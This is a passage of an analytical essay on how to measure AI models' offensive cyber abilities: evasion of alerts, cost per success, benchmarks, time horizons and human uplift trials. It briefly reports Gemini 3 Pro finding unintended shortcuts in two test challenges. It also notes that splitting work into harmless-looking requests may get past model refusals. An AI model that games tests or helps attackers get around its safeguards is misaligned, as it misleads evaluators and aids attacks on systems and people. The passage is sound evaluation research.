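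Astra also solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once, so it failed every attempt on at most two of the evasion challenges. It can apparently evade detection on most of them, but not reliably. For many hacking tasks, one success in several attempts is enough, because an attacker can try again. But counting any success is a poor measure of evasion, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders, who can then block the attacker or fix the weakness. The success rate on a first attempt is more informative.

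Evasion becomes more important as attacks get longer. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps and each step has a 5% chance of setting off an alert that defenders act on. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing without one is

$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19.$$

If the attacker halves the risk of being noticed at each step to 2.5%, the chance of finishing unnoticed more than doubles, to 44%, even though the attacker is no better at breaking into anything.

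An alert only helps if somebody reacts before the attack is over, so evaluators need to record when alerts occur as well as whether they do. If an attack on a network like Zero Energy set off an alert after one hour, a team that cut off the intruder within four hours would stop even the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs. A team that took 20 hours would be too late for at least half of those runs, but in time to stop at least half of GPT-6 Astra's. The newer model could therefore do more damage to a slow defender even if it set off as many alerts as the older one.

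Evaluators can learn some of this without a full security team. They could log every alert that standard security software produces during a run and report how far the model had got at the first serious one. Experienced analysts could then review the logs, without knowing which alerts came from the attack, and say when they would have intervened. For a fair test, the range would also have to simulate ordinary office activity, because real analysts spend much of their time on false alarms. If only the attacker is active, every unusual event is suspicious.

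### Tests closer to live defence

*PACEbench*, a 2025 benchmark by Liu, Huang and colleagues, adds defences to tests built on known web flaws. In the simplest of its four kinds of scenario, the agent attacks one vulnerable machine. In the second, it faces a mix of vulnerable and harmless machines, and in the third, it has to break into several machines in sequence. The fourth puts a web application firewall, a filter that blocks suspicious requests, in front of the vulnerable site. None of the seven models tested got past these defences.

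The scenario with harmless machines corrects a weakness of most benchmarks, in which the agent knows that its target has a flaw. The result on defences is harder to interpret. The models also struggled with the more complex scenarios that had no firewall, so some of their failures may have had little to do with the defence. They also date from 2025 and are much weaker than the models that solved Zero Energy. In addition, a firewall is an automatic filter that doesn't investigate or change its approach. A stronger test would run a current model several times on each flaw, both with and without the firewall, and count only the flaws that the model can exploit when the firewall is absent.

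In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues compared ten security professionals with six existing AI agents and with ARTEMIS, their own scaffold, which divides the work among several agents and checks reported flaws before submitting them. The professionals and agents all looked for vulnerabilities that nobody had planted in a large university's live network of about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets.

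ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It found nine valid vulnerabilities, and 82% of its submissions were valid. Most of the professionals did better than existing scaffolds such as OpenAI's Codex. As in the earlier benchmarks, the scaffold made a large difference. The agents were good at searching systematically and pursuing several targets at once, but they raised more false alarms than the professionals and had trouble with graphical interfaces.

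The study ranked participants on the vulnerabilities they found and demonstrated, not on whether they took over the network, so finishing "ahead of nine of ten professionals" doesn't show an ability to break into defended organisations. Ten professionals are also a small group, and an authorised tester who has to avoid damaging a university's systems works differently from a criminal.

The defence wasn't fully live either, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through flagged activity they would otherwise have interrupted. This was sensible, because the test was meant to compare how well people and agents find flaws, and blocking some participants early would have spoiled the comparison. But ARTEMIS therefore shares Zero Energy's most important limitation, even though its network was real. To find out whether a model can get through a defended network, testers would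 need defenders who don't know when the attack is coming and are free to stop it.

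## What should be measured besides whether the attack succeeded?

Suppose a tester runs two models repeatedly against the same ten servers, and both score 40%. Model A gets into every server in 40% of its attempts. Model B always gets into the same four servers and never into the other six. If the attempts are independent, the share of servers that model A gets into at least once in five attempts is

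$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^5 \approx 0.92,$$

or 92%. For model B it is still 40%.

### Why repeated attempts matter

This difference matters a lot to an attacker who wants the records of one particular clinic. With model A, they will probably get in if they keep trying, whereas model B gets them in on the first attempt or never, so retrying after a failure wastes money. The difference matters much less to a criminal who would be happy with any clinic, because both models succeed on 40% of first attempts and the criminal can move on to another clinic after a failure.

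Real models fall in between. GPT-6 Astra averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench but, according to Irregular, solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. If it had behaved like model B, it would have averaged 90%, so it must have been unreliable on some of the nine, and an attacker could make up for that by retrying. The fixed-scaffold agent in *CyberEvolver* was closer to model B. It gained very little from extra attempts, so most of its failures were on tasks it couldn't solve at all.

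The number of tasks a model solves at least once depends on how many attempts it gets. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task per attempt has a 23% chance of solving it within five attempts and a 92% chance within 50. Readers can interpret the count only if the tester publishes the number of attempts and the success rate for each target.

### Expected cost per success

Retries cost money, so a tester can also ask how much an attacker would have to spend. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes a metric called *expected cost per success*, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. Suppose every attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. The attacker pays $c$ for an attempt and, with probability $1-p$, is back where they started. The expected cost $E$ therefore satisfies

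$$E = c + (1-p)E \quad\Rightarrow\quad E = \frac{c}{p}.$$

In an invented example, a model that costs \$10 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time has an expected cost of \$200 per success. A stronger model that costs \$120 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time has an expected cost of \$300 per success. The stronger model succeeds eight times as often, but each success costs the attacker \$100 more on average.

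These are averages, so an unlucky attacker pays more. Someone who spends \$200 on the cheap model has a 36% chance of failing every time. To be 95% sure of at least one success, they need 59 attempts with the cheap model (\$590) or six with the stronger one (\$720).

In one of its own challenges, which involved the misuse of a cryptographic scheme, Irregular found that a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at \$3.81 per run, or \$224 per success. In another, the model had to move between machines and exploit a known flaw, and it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at \$40.18 per run, or \$965 per success. Many criminals could afford either sum, and Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved.

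That conclusion is too strong, because success rates this low can rest on very few successes. For example, one success in 24 runs gives a rate of about 4.16%. Irregular doesn't publish the number of runs, but if it was 24, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would be roughly 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost could be anywhere from about \$190 to \$38,000.

The expected cost of a success also depends on when the tester gives up on a run. In the \$965 challenge, the average successful run cost only \$7.15, because the model stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing run can continue to the limit of 1,000 turns. If every success came within the first \$10, an attacker who stopped all runs at that point would reduce the expected cost to \$240 or less. Irregular's finding that Astra's successful runs were much cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's doesn't establish how much a success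 costs with either model, because it leaves out the failed runs.

If the model never succeeds, the formula gives no number, but the total spending still gives a rough lower bound on the expected cost of a success. After $n$ failures in a row, the true success rate is probably below $3/n$ (with 95% confidence, for reasonably large $n$), so the expected cost is probably more than a third of what the tester has spent. Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after \$10,000 with one that the tester abandons after \$2. The \$2 test shows almost nothing, but if the \$10,000 went to many failed runs, a success probably costs more than about \$3,300.

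### When does the formula fail?

The formula fails for model B, whose attempts at the same server aren't independent. At \$120 per attempt and an average success rate of 40%, it gives \$300 per success. But a success costs \$120 on four of the servers, and the model never succeeds on the other six, however much is spent. The \$300 is still the correct average for a criminal who tries each new target only once.

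It also fails if an unsuccessful attempt makes the next one harder. Suppose every failure has a 10% chance of alerting defenders, who then close the route for good. An attacker who keeps trying until they succeed or the route closes gets in with probability

$$\frac{p}{p + 0.1(1-p)}.$$

This is 34% for the cheap model in the earlier example and 87% for the stronger one. An attacker with a single valuable target would choose the stronger model even though its expected cost per success is higher in the test. Irregular makes the same distinction between criminals who attack many targets and state-backed groups for which detection has serious consequences. Expected cost per success is a suitable metric for the criminals, but the chance of succeeding within a few attempts matters more for the state-backed groups.

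The metric normally includes only the cost of running the model. A real attacker also has to build or buy a scaffold, pay for servers and spend time choosing targets. Prices also change, so Irregular suggests publishing the number of tokens alongside the cost in dollars.

The cost of completing a task can fall very quickly even when the success rate doesn't change. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares commercial models with models that anyone can download. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost \$12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost \$0.28, or 98% less. The comparison uses advertised prices and leaves out every task on which either model was unreliable, so the saving could be much smaller on hard tasks.

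### Is the attack worth the money?

A criminal has a financial reason to attack only if the expected proceeds exceed the cost, including the risk of getting caught. An expected cost of \$200 is small compared with the ransom a hospital might pay, but it's too much to spend on attacking a home computer with little of value on it. A fall in cost from \$200 to \$20 could therefore make many low-value targets worth attacking, even if the model got no better at breaking in.

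The price of human labour is another useful comparison. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, which would cost \$2,000 at an assumed \$100 per hour. A run of 100 million tokens on that range cost about \$85 with Claude Opus 4.6, but no model from that period completed it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the harder Zero Energy range cost \$168 and succeeded. Using a model saves an attacker money only if they would otherwise have paid for the labour, which is part of the question of uplift.

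### Prices for flaws and stolen funds

Some benchmarks express results in money. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 flaws from 25 real software systems. Each flaw had earned someone a bug bounty, a reward that an organisation pays for reporting or fixing a flaw. The bounties ranged from \$10 to \$30,485. In one system, an AI developer platform called Lunary, a logged-in user could delete another customer's project because the code didn't check who owned it.

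Each flaw appears in three tasks. The agent must find a flaw without being told what it is, exploit one from a detailed description, or patch one without breaking the program. In the finding task, an exploit counts if it works on the current version but fails once the testers patch one of the known flaws, much as in CyberGym.

With up to three attempts per task, OpenAI's Codex with the model o3 was the best agent at finding flaws. It found five of the 40 flaws (12.5%), with bounties totalling \$3,720, or \$744 on average. Its tokens cost an estimated \$123, apparently for all 40 tasks, or about \$25 per flaw found. That cost excludes the work of checking reports and discussing them with the software's maintainers, which can take weeks.

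Dollar values show differences between agents that the success rate does not. Three agents each found 5% of the flaws, but their bounties totalled \$1,025, \$1,350 and \$2,400. The totals can also depend heavily on a single task. The highest total was \$3,720, so no agent found the \$30,485 flaw. An agent that found only that flaw would have scored 2.5% but earned about eight times the highest total.

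The bounty an organisation offers for reporting a flaw depends partly on the flaw's severity, but also on the organisation's budget and how many researchers it wants to attract. A small volunteer project may offer very little for a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use. Zhang and colleagues give dollar values for finding and patching flaws but not for exploiting them, and they acknowledge that their totals leave out the possible harm from attacks.

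EVMbench comes closer to measuring a loss. OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec built it around *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer digital money automatically. It contains 120 contract flaws from 40 security audits. Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits* explains that the agent attacks a contract on a private test blockchain, and the grader checks whether the balances have changed as they would in a theft. Draining the funds is the attacker's final goal when a contract holds money, so this grader covers more of the attack than one that checks only for a crash. According to Paradigm, the best models exploited less than 20% of the critical fund-draining bugs when work on the benchmark began, and GPT-5.3-Codex later exploited more than 70%.

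*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) tested whether this result carries over to real thefts. It used 22 attacks that happened after every tested model was released, so the models can't have seen the answers in training. Each agent received a copy of the blockchain from just before the theft and had to make a net profit. Five agents tried all 22 attacks, and none of the 110 attempts succeeded, although the agent that was best at finding flaws identified 65% of the flaws.

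Someone had already carried out each of these thefts, so the agents didn't fail because the tasks were impossible. Contamination is only one possible reason for the drop from 72% to zero. The new test was also harder, because the agents had to look up the state of the blockchain, obtain the tokens needed for the attack and cover their costs, all without hints. For any one agent, zero out of 22 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 13%. The experiments ended in early March 2026, before the release of Mythos Preview and the Astra models, so they are weak evidence about what current models can do. Zhou works for BlockSec, a company that secures smart contracts, and so has some interest in the conclusion that human auditors remain necessary.

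Even an exact count of stolen funds would not measure the harm an attack causes. A test's designers choose how much money a contract holds, and the same code could hold \$100 or \$100 million on a real blockchain. The attacker's gain can also be far smaller than the victims' loss. If criminals encrypt a clinic's records and receive a \$20,000 ransom, the harm includes delayed treatment and weeks of repair work. Someone who attacks a power station for political reasons may cause harm without earning anything.

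### How much does the tester's effort change the score?

To see how much elicitation can change a score, AISI and Irregular gave larger budgets to models released up to November 2025 and described the results in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used software that condensed the earlier part of a run so the model could keep track of it.

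Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models benefited more from the extra tokens than older ones, which tended to get stuck. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run at the 50-million limit cost about \$10, so an attacker could easily afford a budget that many testers had considered unusually large.

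As an illustration, AISI says that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If cost is proportional to the token budget, each attempt costs 25 times as much but succeeds six times as often, so the cost per success roughly quadruples. The larger budget may still be worthwhile, because some of the additional successes may be on targets that the model could never break with the smaller one.

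The two organisations also plotted the cost per success against the token budget for difficult challenges. The cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as successes become more common, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail. They suggest looking for the lowest point on the curve.

The token budget matters at least as much on long attacks. In a 2026 study of seven models on two cyber ranges, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The person running the model needed no particular skill for this. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million, which AISI uses in some other tests, would have stopped that run about 3% of the way through.

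The scaffold matters too, but no single scaffold is always best. In BountyBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 67.5% of the flaws with a simple scaffold and 57.5% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. But it patched 87.5% with Claude Code and only 60% with the simple scaffold. Peng and colleagues compared scaffolds while keeping the model the same, and an open-source one did better than the developers' own in five of six comparisons, by 1.7 to 5 percentage points. They also found that GPT-5.2's exploit success rate on EVMbench was 8 percentage points higher at its low reasoning setting than at its highest. More computing power doesn't always help, so a tester has to try several settings.

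Hints can matter more than either. In EVMbench, giving an agent human-written context about the task raised its exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%. BountyBench's agents found flaws worth \$9,700 in total without help and \$18,705 when told the general type of weakness. There are fewer than 1,000 standard types, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent could try each one. An attacker without this hint could therefore make up for it by spending more.

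A reported score is usually a lower bound on what the model can do in that test, because the tester has tried only some of the possible scaffolds, budgets and prompts. But contamination, a faulty grader or a misconfigured network can inflate the score, and even a valid lower bound applies only to the test, so the model may do worse against defended systems. The model's name can also be too vague to identify which version was tested. AISI's better results for Mythos Preview in May came from a newer version than the one it had tested in April.

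### Time horizons

Success rates from different benchmarks aren't on a common scale. A *time horizon* provides one by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. The research non-profit METR developed the method for software tasks, and several groups have applied it to hacking.

The tester first needs a human time for every task. AISI timed experts on more than a third of the tasks in its suite and asked experts to estimate the rest. The tester then runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. METR's standard method uses a logistic curve, which can be written as

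$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $P(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ determines how sharply this chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. If $\beta$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter as long, so a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes a similar pattern in METR's data, where the horizon had to double about twice for success on tasks of a given length to rise from 50% to 80%.

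AISI's estimates of the rate of progress have changed quickly. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

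AISI's latest published doubling time appears to be 4.7 months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* cites attack figures for November 2026 but still gives a doubling time of "under five months" for February, and says only that the strongest models since then are improving faster.

A newer figure would be hard to produce with the same tasks. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If a model never fails on the longest tasks, the tester can't tell at what task length its success rate would begin to fall, so the fitted horizon is mostly a guess. AISI could calculate horizons only because it limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task and used a simple scaffold. Without the token limit, success rates were too high to calculate them.

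The measured horizon depends strongly on the token budget, so it means little unless the budget is also stated. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, used the same method with ten security professionals and found that the horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. When it raised the budget from two million to ten million tokens, the measured horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, a gain that large would take about ten months of progress.

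The human times are another weak point. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) relied partly on how long the fastest team took to solve a puzzle in a competition. A reader objected that a typical expert would need much longer, and Peters agreed that this could help explain why the resulting horizons were so much shorter than METR's. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used the median participant in a hacking competition with thousands of teams, and obtained a horizon of about one hour. If the fastest team takes a tenth as long as the median participant on every task, using the fastest team's times makes every horizon ten times shorter but doesn't change the doubling time. The trend therefore depends less than the horizons do on whose times are used, provided that the ratio between those times is about the same for short and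 long tasks.

The time a task takes people is also an imperfect measure of how hard it is for a model. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, argues that the whole curve of a model's success rate against human time is more informative than the 50% point alone. An attacker with one chance would want to know which tasks the model completes 95% of the time, while one who can easily retry might be interested in tasks it completes 5% of the time.

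The doubling time has held up reasonably well. AISI's February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, and AISI calculates a similar 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. But AISI had too few cyber ranges to include them in the estimate, so its trend comes entirely from self-contained tasks. A model that reliably completes a 12-hour self-contained task could still fail at a one-hour attack on a network that someone is monitoring.

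## How much does the model add to what attackers can already do?

A time horizon compares a model working alone with a skilled person working alone. To measure a model's uplift, a tester has to compare what the same attacker achieves with and without it. An attacker without the model still has search engines, free hacking tools and published exploits, and may be able to pay for help.

Uplift also depends on whether the comparison allows older AI models. In an invented example, a novice breaks into the clinic's server 20% of the time with a search engine, 35% of the time with a model that anyone can already download, and 40% of the time with a new model. The new model adds 5 points compared with the older model and 20 points compared with using no AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI as its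 baseline, which suits an estimate of AI's total effect. A developer deciding whether to release the new model also needs to know the 5-point increase. But if four models in a row each add 5 points and every developer compares its model only with the previous one, each release looks minor, even though the novice's success rate has doubled from 20% to 40%.

### The same model in different hands

A model that can write a browser exploit in an hour may add little for a state agency that already employs people who write them. If the agency already gets into 90% of its targets, its success rate can rise by 10 percentage points at most. A criminal who could never have written the exploit might see their success rate rise from zero to 30%.

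A model that needs expert guidance can help experts more than novices. Suppose it produces an exploit that almost works but can't diagnose why it fails on the target's software version. An experienced exploit writer could fix the problem in an afternoon and save three weeks of work, but a novice who couldn't fix it would still have no working exploit.

In this case, the agency's success rate might not improve at all. But if each operation takes one week instead of four, the same team can attack four times as many targets. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) calls this throughput uplift and distinguishes it from capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks. A study that counts only successful break-ins can miss throughput uplift.

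### Google DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework for identifying which parts of an attack a model would have to make easier before attackers gained much. They began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence group. The catalogue covers the use of Gemini, Google's model, by known persistent hacking groups, which are usually state-backed, so it is a better guide to those groups than to novices.

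Using this catalogue and records of real breaches, the team chose seven representative attack chains:

- phishing
- malware such as ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a site with traffic
- interception of traffic between two parties
- SQL injection, which slips database commands into a website's input
- cross-site scripting, which plants code that runs in other visitors' browsers
- zero-day attacks.

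One selection criterion was that AI seemed likely to help, so the seven aren't a neutral sample of all attacks.

To find which phases of an attack take the most resources, the team asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat 13 major attacks, including the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010 and the Equifax data breach of 2017. The experts estimated the working days and other expenses for a Google security expert of median skill working without AI tools. The team called a phase a *bottleneck* if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

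| Phase | What the attacker does | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malware or exploit | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a flaw to gain access | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures lasting access | 2 | 3% |
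| Command and control | Directs the captured machines | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | 5 | 18% |

A single attack can change these averages a lot. Without the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, the last phase's share falls from 17.6% to 11%, and its average cost from \$525,000 to \$16,500. The estimates also describe only one kind of attacker. A phase that takes a Google expert a day may be impossible for a novice, so experts and novices can have different bottlenecks.

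The team then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges aimed at these bottlenecks, which came from Pattern Labs (now called Irregular). The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge. It solved 11 challenges: both trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. Rodriguez and colleagues judged that models of the time mainly made attackers faster and let them work at a larger scale, and that this model wouldn't enable breakthroughs.

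They also concluded that evaluators were neglecting skills such as evading detection, where the model solved 40% of the challenges, compared with 6.25% for exploiting vulnerabilities. Those percentages fit six successes out of 15 and one out of 16. The gap is a reason to test evasion more, but the evasion challenges may have been easier.

The framework calls for a score that measures how much a model reduces an attacker's costs. The published results are solve rates, which are only a proxy for that reduction. A model might solve a challenge that an expert could finish in ten minutes anyway, or fail one after completing most of the steps.

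According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 2.5 models solved six of the 12 hard challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November 2025. Some of the improvement since Gemini 2.0 Flash may come from the test conditions. The later agent could search the web, had 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge, and needed only one success to solve it. Gemini 3 Pro found unintended shortcuts in two of the 11 challenges it solved, although experts who read the records thought it could probably have solved both as intended.

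Google DeepMind had expected this and built 13 harder challenges, each simulating an attack from start to finish, which together cover all seven chains. Gemini 3 Pro solved none of them. Largely for this reason, the company judged that the model had passed its early-warning level but not the level at which it would expect severe additional harm. It reached the same conclusion about Gemini 3.1 Pro in the February 2026 model card, which ConductAtlas quotes. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step range. The two tests aren't comparable in difficulty, but it was no longer typical for leading models to score zero on tests of whole attacks.

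### When does one cheaper step matter?

The reasoning behind the search for bottlenecks is simple arithmetic. If a step accounts for a share $s$ of an attack's cost and a model cuts the cost of that step by a fraction $r$, the total falls by

$$s \times r.$$

In a hypothetical attack that costs \$10,000, a model that cuts the cost of a \$500 step by 90% saves the attacker \$450, or 4.5% of the total. If the step costs \$5,000, the same cut saves \$4,500, or 45%. No model can save more than the step originally cost, so even a very high score on a cheap step is weak evidence of uplift.

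After the larger cut, the attack costs \$5,500, of which \$5,000 is for the other steps. An even better model for the same step could save at most another 9%. The other steps are now the bottleneck, so further gains on a benchmark built around the old one will hardly help the attacker.

All this assumes that the other steps cost the same as before. That was reasonable in February 2024, when DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) found no evidence that language models could complete several phases of an attack without a person stepping in. The agents that solved The Last Ones and Zero Energy did complete several. If one agent makes every step 90% cheaper, the \$10,000 attack costs \$1,000, however the cost was divided among the steps. Adding up the savings on each step could also miss the work of passing results from one specialist to the next, which a single agent avoids.

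Attackers can also substitute one step for another. An attacker who pays a specialist for every exploit has to study the target carefully first. If an agent can try dozens of exploits for a few dollars, the attacker can skip much of that research, at least when no one is monitoring the target.

The argument still applies to work that the agent can't do. Suppose \$2,000 of the \$10,000 is spent negotiating the ransom and laundering the money, and the agent makes everything else 99% cheaper. The attack then costs \$2,080, 96% of it for negotiation and laundering, so better hacking could save the criminal at most another \$80 per attack.

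Cost is also a poor measure for someone who lacks a skill altogether. Imagine a novice who has an 80% chance of completing each of two steps but only a 2% chance of completing a third. If the chances are independent, the whole attack succeeds

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.02 \approx 1.3\%$$

of the time. A model that raises the third chance to 60% raises the total to 38%, about 30 times as high. The third step might be just 5% of an expert's working time, in which case the cost calculation would have put the benefit at less than 5%. Murray and colleagues, who build on the bottleneck approach, put more emphasis on the likelihood of completing each step than on its cost. That seems the better choice for novices, while cost may say more about professionals who can already complete every step.

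### How a trial with people works

Researchers can measure uplift more directly by giving a model to some people and not to others. In a typical design, they sort volunteers by skill and randomly assign the people at each level to work with or without the model. Both groups get the same targets, time, tools and internet access. Without random assignment, the people who use AI might do better because they were already more skilled or motivated.

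It's hard to keep the control group away from AI when ordinary search engines produce AI-written answers. In the biology study *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the platform that participants used tracked all calls to language models. *LLM Novice Uplift* also reports that giving participants the scientific paper behind one task probably reduced the measured uplift, because nobody had to find it. A hacking trial that tells everyone which flaw to exploit would have the same problem.

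Researchers can count full completions or completed steps, as on a cyber range. If hardly anyone finishes, they can't use completion rates to distinguish people with AI from people without it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports such a case from a trial of laboratory skills with 153 novices, in which 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of people with only the internet completed the whole workflow.

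For a trial that compares completion rates, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2},$$

where $p_0$ is the completion rate without the model and $p_1$ the rate with it. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a rise from 40% to 58%, researchers need about 117 people in each group, or 468 in total if they want separate answers for novices and experienced people. To detect a rise from 40% to 45%, they need about 1,530 in each group. Since few trials can recruit so many hackers, a result of "no significant uplift" is often compatible with an uplift that would matter.

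In a *crossover* design, each participant works both with and without AI. This largely cancels out differences in skill, so the study needs fewer people. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a study of AI help in patching flaws, set a target of 60 participants to detect a medium-sized effect with this design. But people learn from the first task, so half should start with AI and half without.

### What the trials have found

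The evidence from people attacking computer systems is limited, and most of it concerns models that are now out of date. In 2024, Meta tested 62 of its employees, half of them with experience in offensive security. They attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet and then a different one of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. Neither the novices nor the experts gained significantly from the model. Everyone used the model second, so practice would have made it look more helpful than it was, which makes the lack of a significant gain more convincing. But with 31 people in each skill group, Meta could have detected only a large effect.

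*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial, which AISI commissioned from the research organisation RAND. The 157 participants, who were novices or had a technical background, attempted three attack chains between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had none.

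On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant.

The trial can't rule out a large benefit for novices, so their 18-point uplift shouldn't be read as zero. If half the participants were novices, about 39 novices had AI and 39 didn't. With completion rates of, for example, 40% without AI and 58% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about −4 to 40 points. The trial also can't establish that novices benefit more than technical people, because the 13-point gap between the two estimates is even less certain than either estimate.

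Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. The comparison also includes only people who finished. If AI helps some weaker participants finish, their slow times are included in the AI group's results, while similar people in the control group don't finish and aren't counted. The comparison would then understate how much time AI saves.

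Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. This matters for crime because people who would have given up in the first hour might continue and become attackers, but gains on early questions don't show that they could finish an attack.

The models refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. This is the right test for someone using an ordinary account, but it understates the uplift for a criminal who knows how to get around refusals. One way to do that may be to split the work into harmless-looking requests. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, introduces a benchmark of eight novice-level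 attacks to test whether models help with such requests.

NeuroGrid, a hacking contest, provides a larger but less reliable comparison. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of 120 teams working with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. Teams registered as either AI-assisted or human-only, so those with AI may have been more skilled or committed.

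Reports on the contest also seem to disagree about who gained most. According to Help Net Security, the advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large productivity gains for experienced teams and weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. The reports may be using different measures. Rank is a poor measure of a team's prior skill because AI may have affected it, so the organisers would have had to measure skill before the contest to find out who benefits most.

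### From chatbots to agents

RAND's trial was out of date by the time it appeared in May 2026. Participants had used the models as chatbots, with up to eight hours for the challenges. In April, RAND researchers had tried the same challenges with Claude Code, an agent that runs commands itself, using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the agent solved every one in less than an hour, for under \$20 in total. Their prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they intervened only when processes stalled.

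The retest had no control group, but the earlier trial provides one for the harder chains. Nearly everyone without AI failed those, so most novices could not have matched the agent's success on their own. This is strong evidence that the 2025 results understate what a novice can now do on these challenges. It doesn't measure uplift, though, because researchers ran the agent, and a real novice might have trouble installing it or noticing that it had stalled. Some of the later runs may also have been easier than the task the participants faced, because in at least one case a model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target.

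Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems now or will very soon. That is plausible for undefended systems that resemble the challenges. Novices can already download exploits for many old flaws, so the agent may mainly help by adapting those exploits and carrying out the steps that follow.

The researchers also note that defenders can use the same models, which attack-only tests leave out. If the clinic's technician uses an agent to find and patch the upload flaw before the novice arrives, the novice's uplift against that server could be zero. Measuring this effect would require a trial in which both sides have AI in some runs and neither does in others, and the result would depend on the defenders' skill.

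## Do real attackers use the capabilities that the tests measure?

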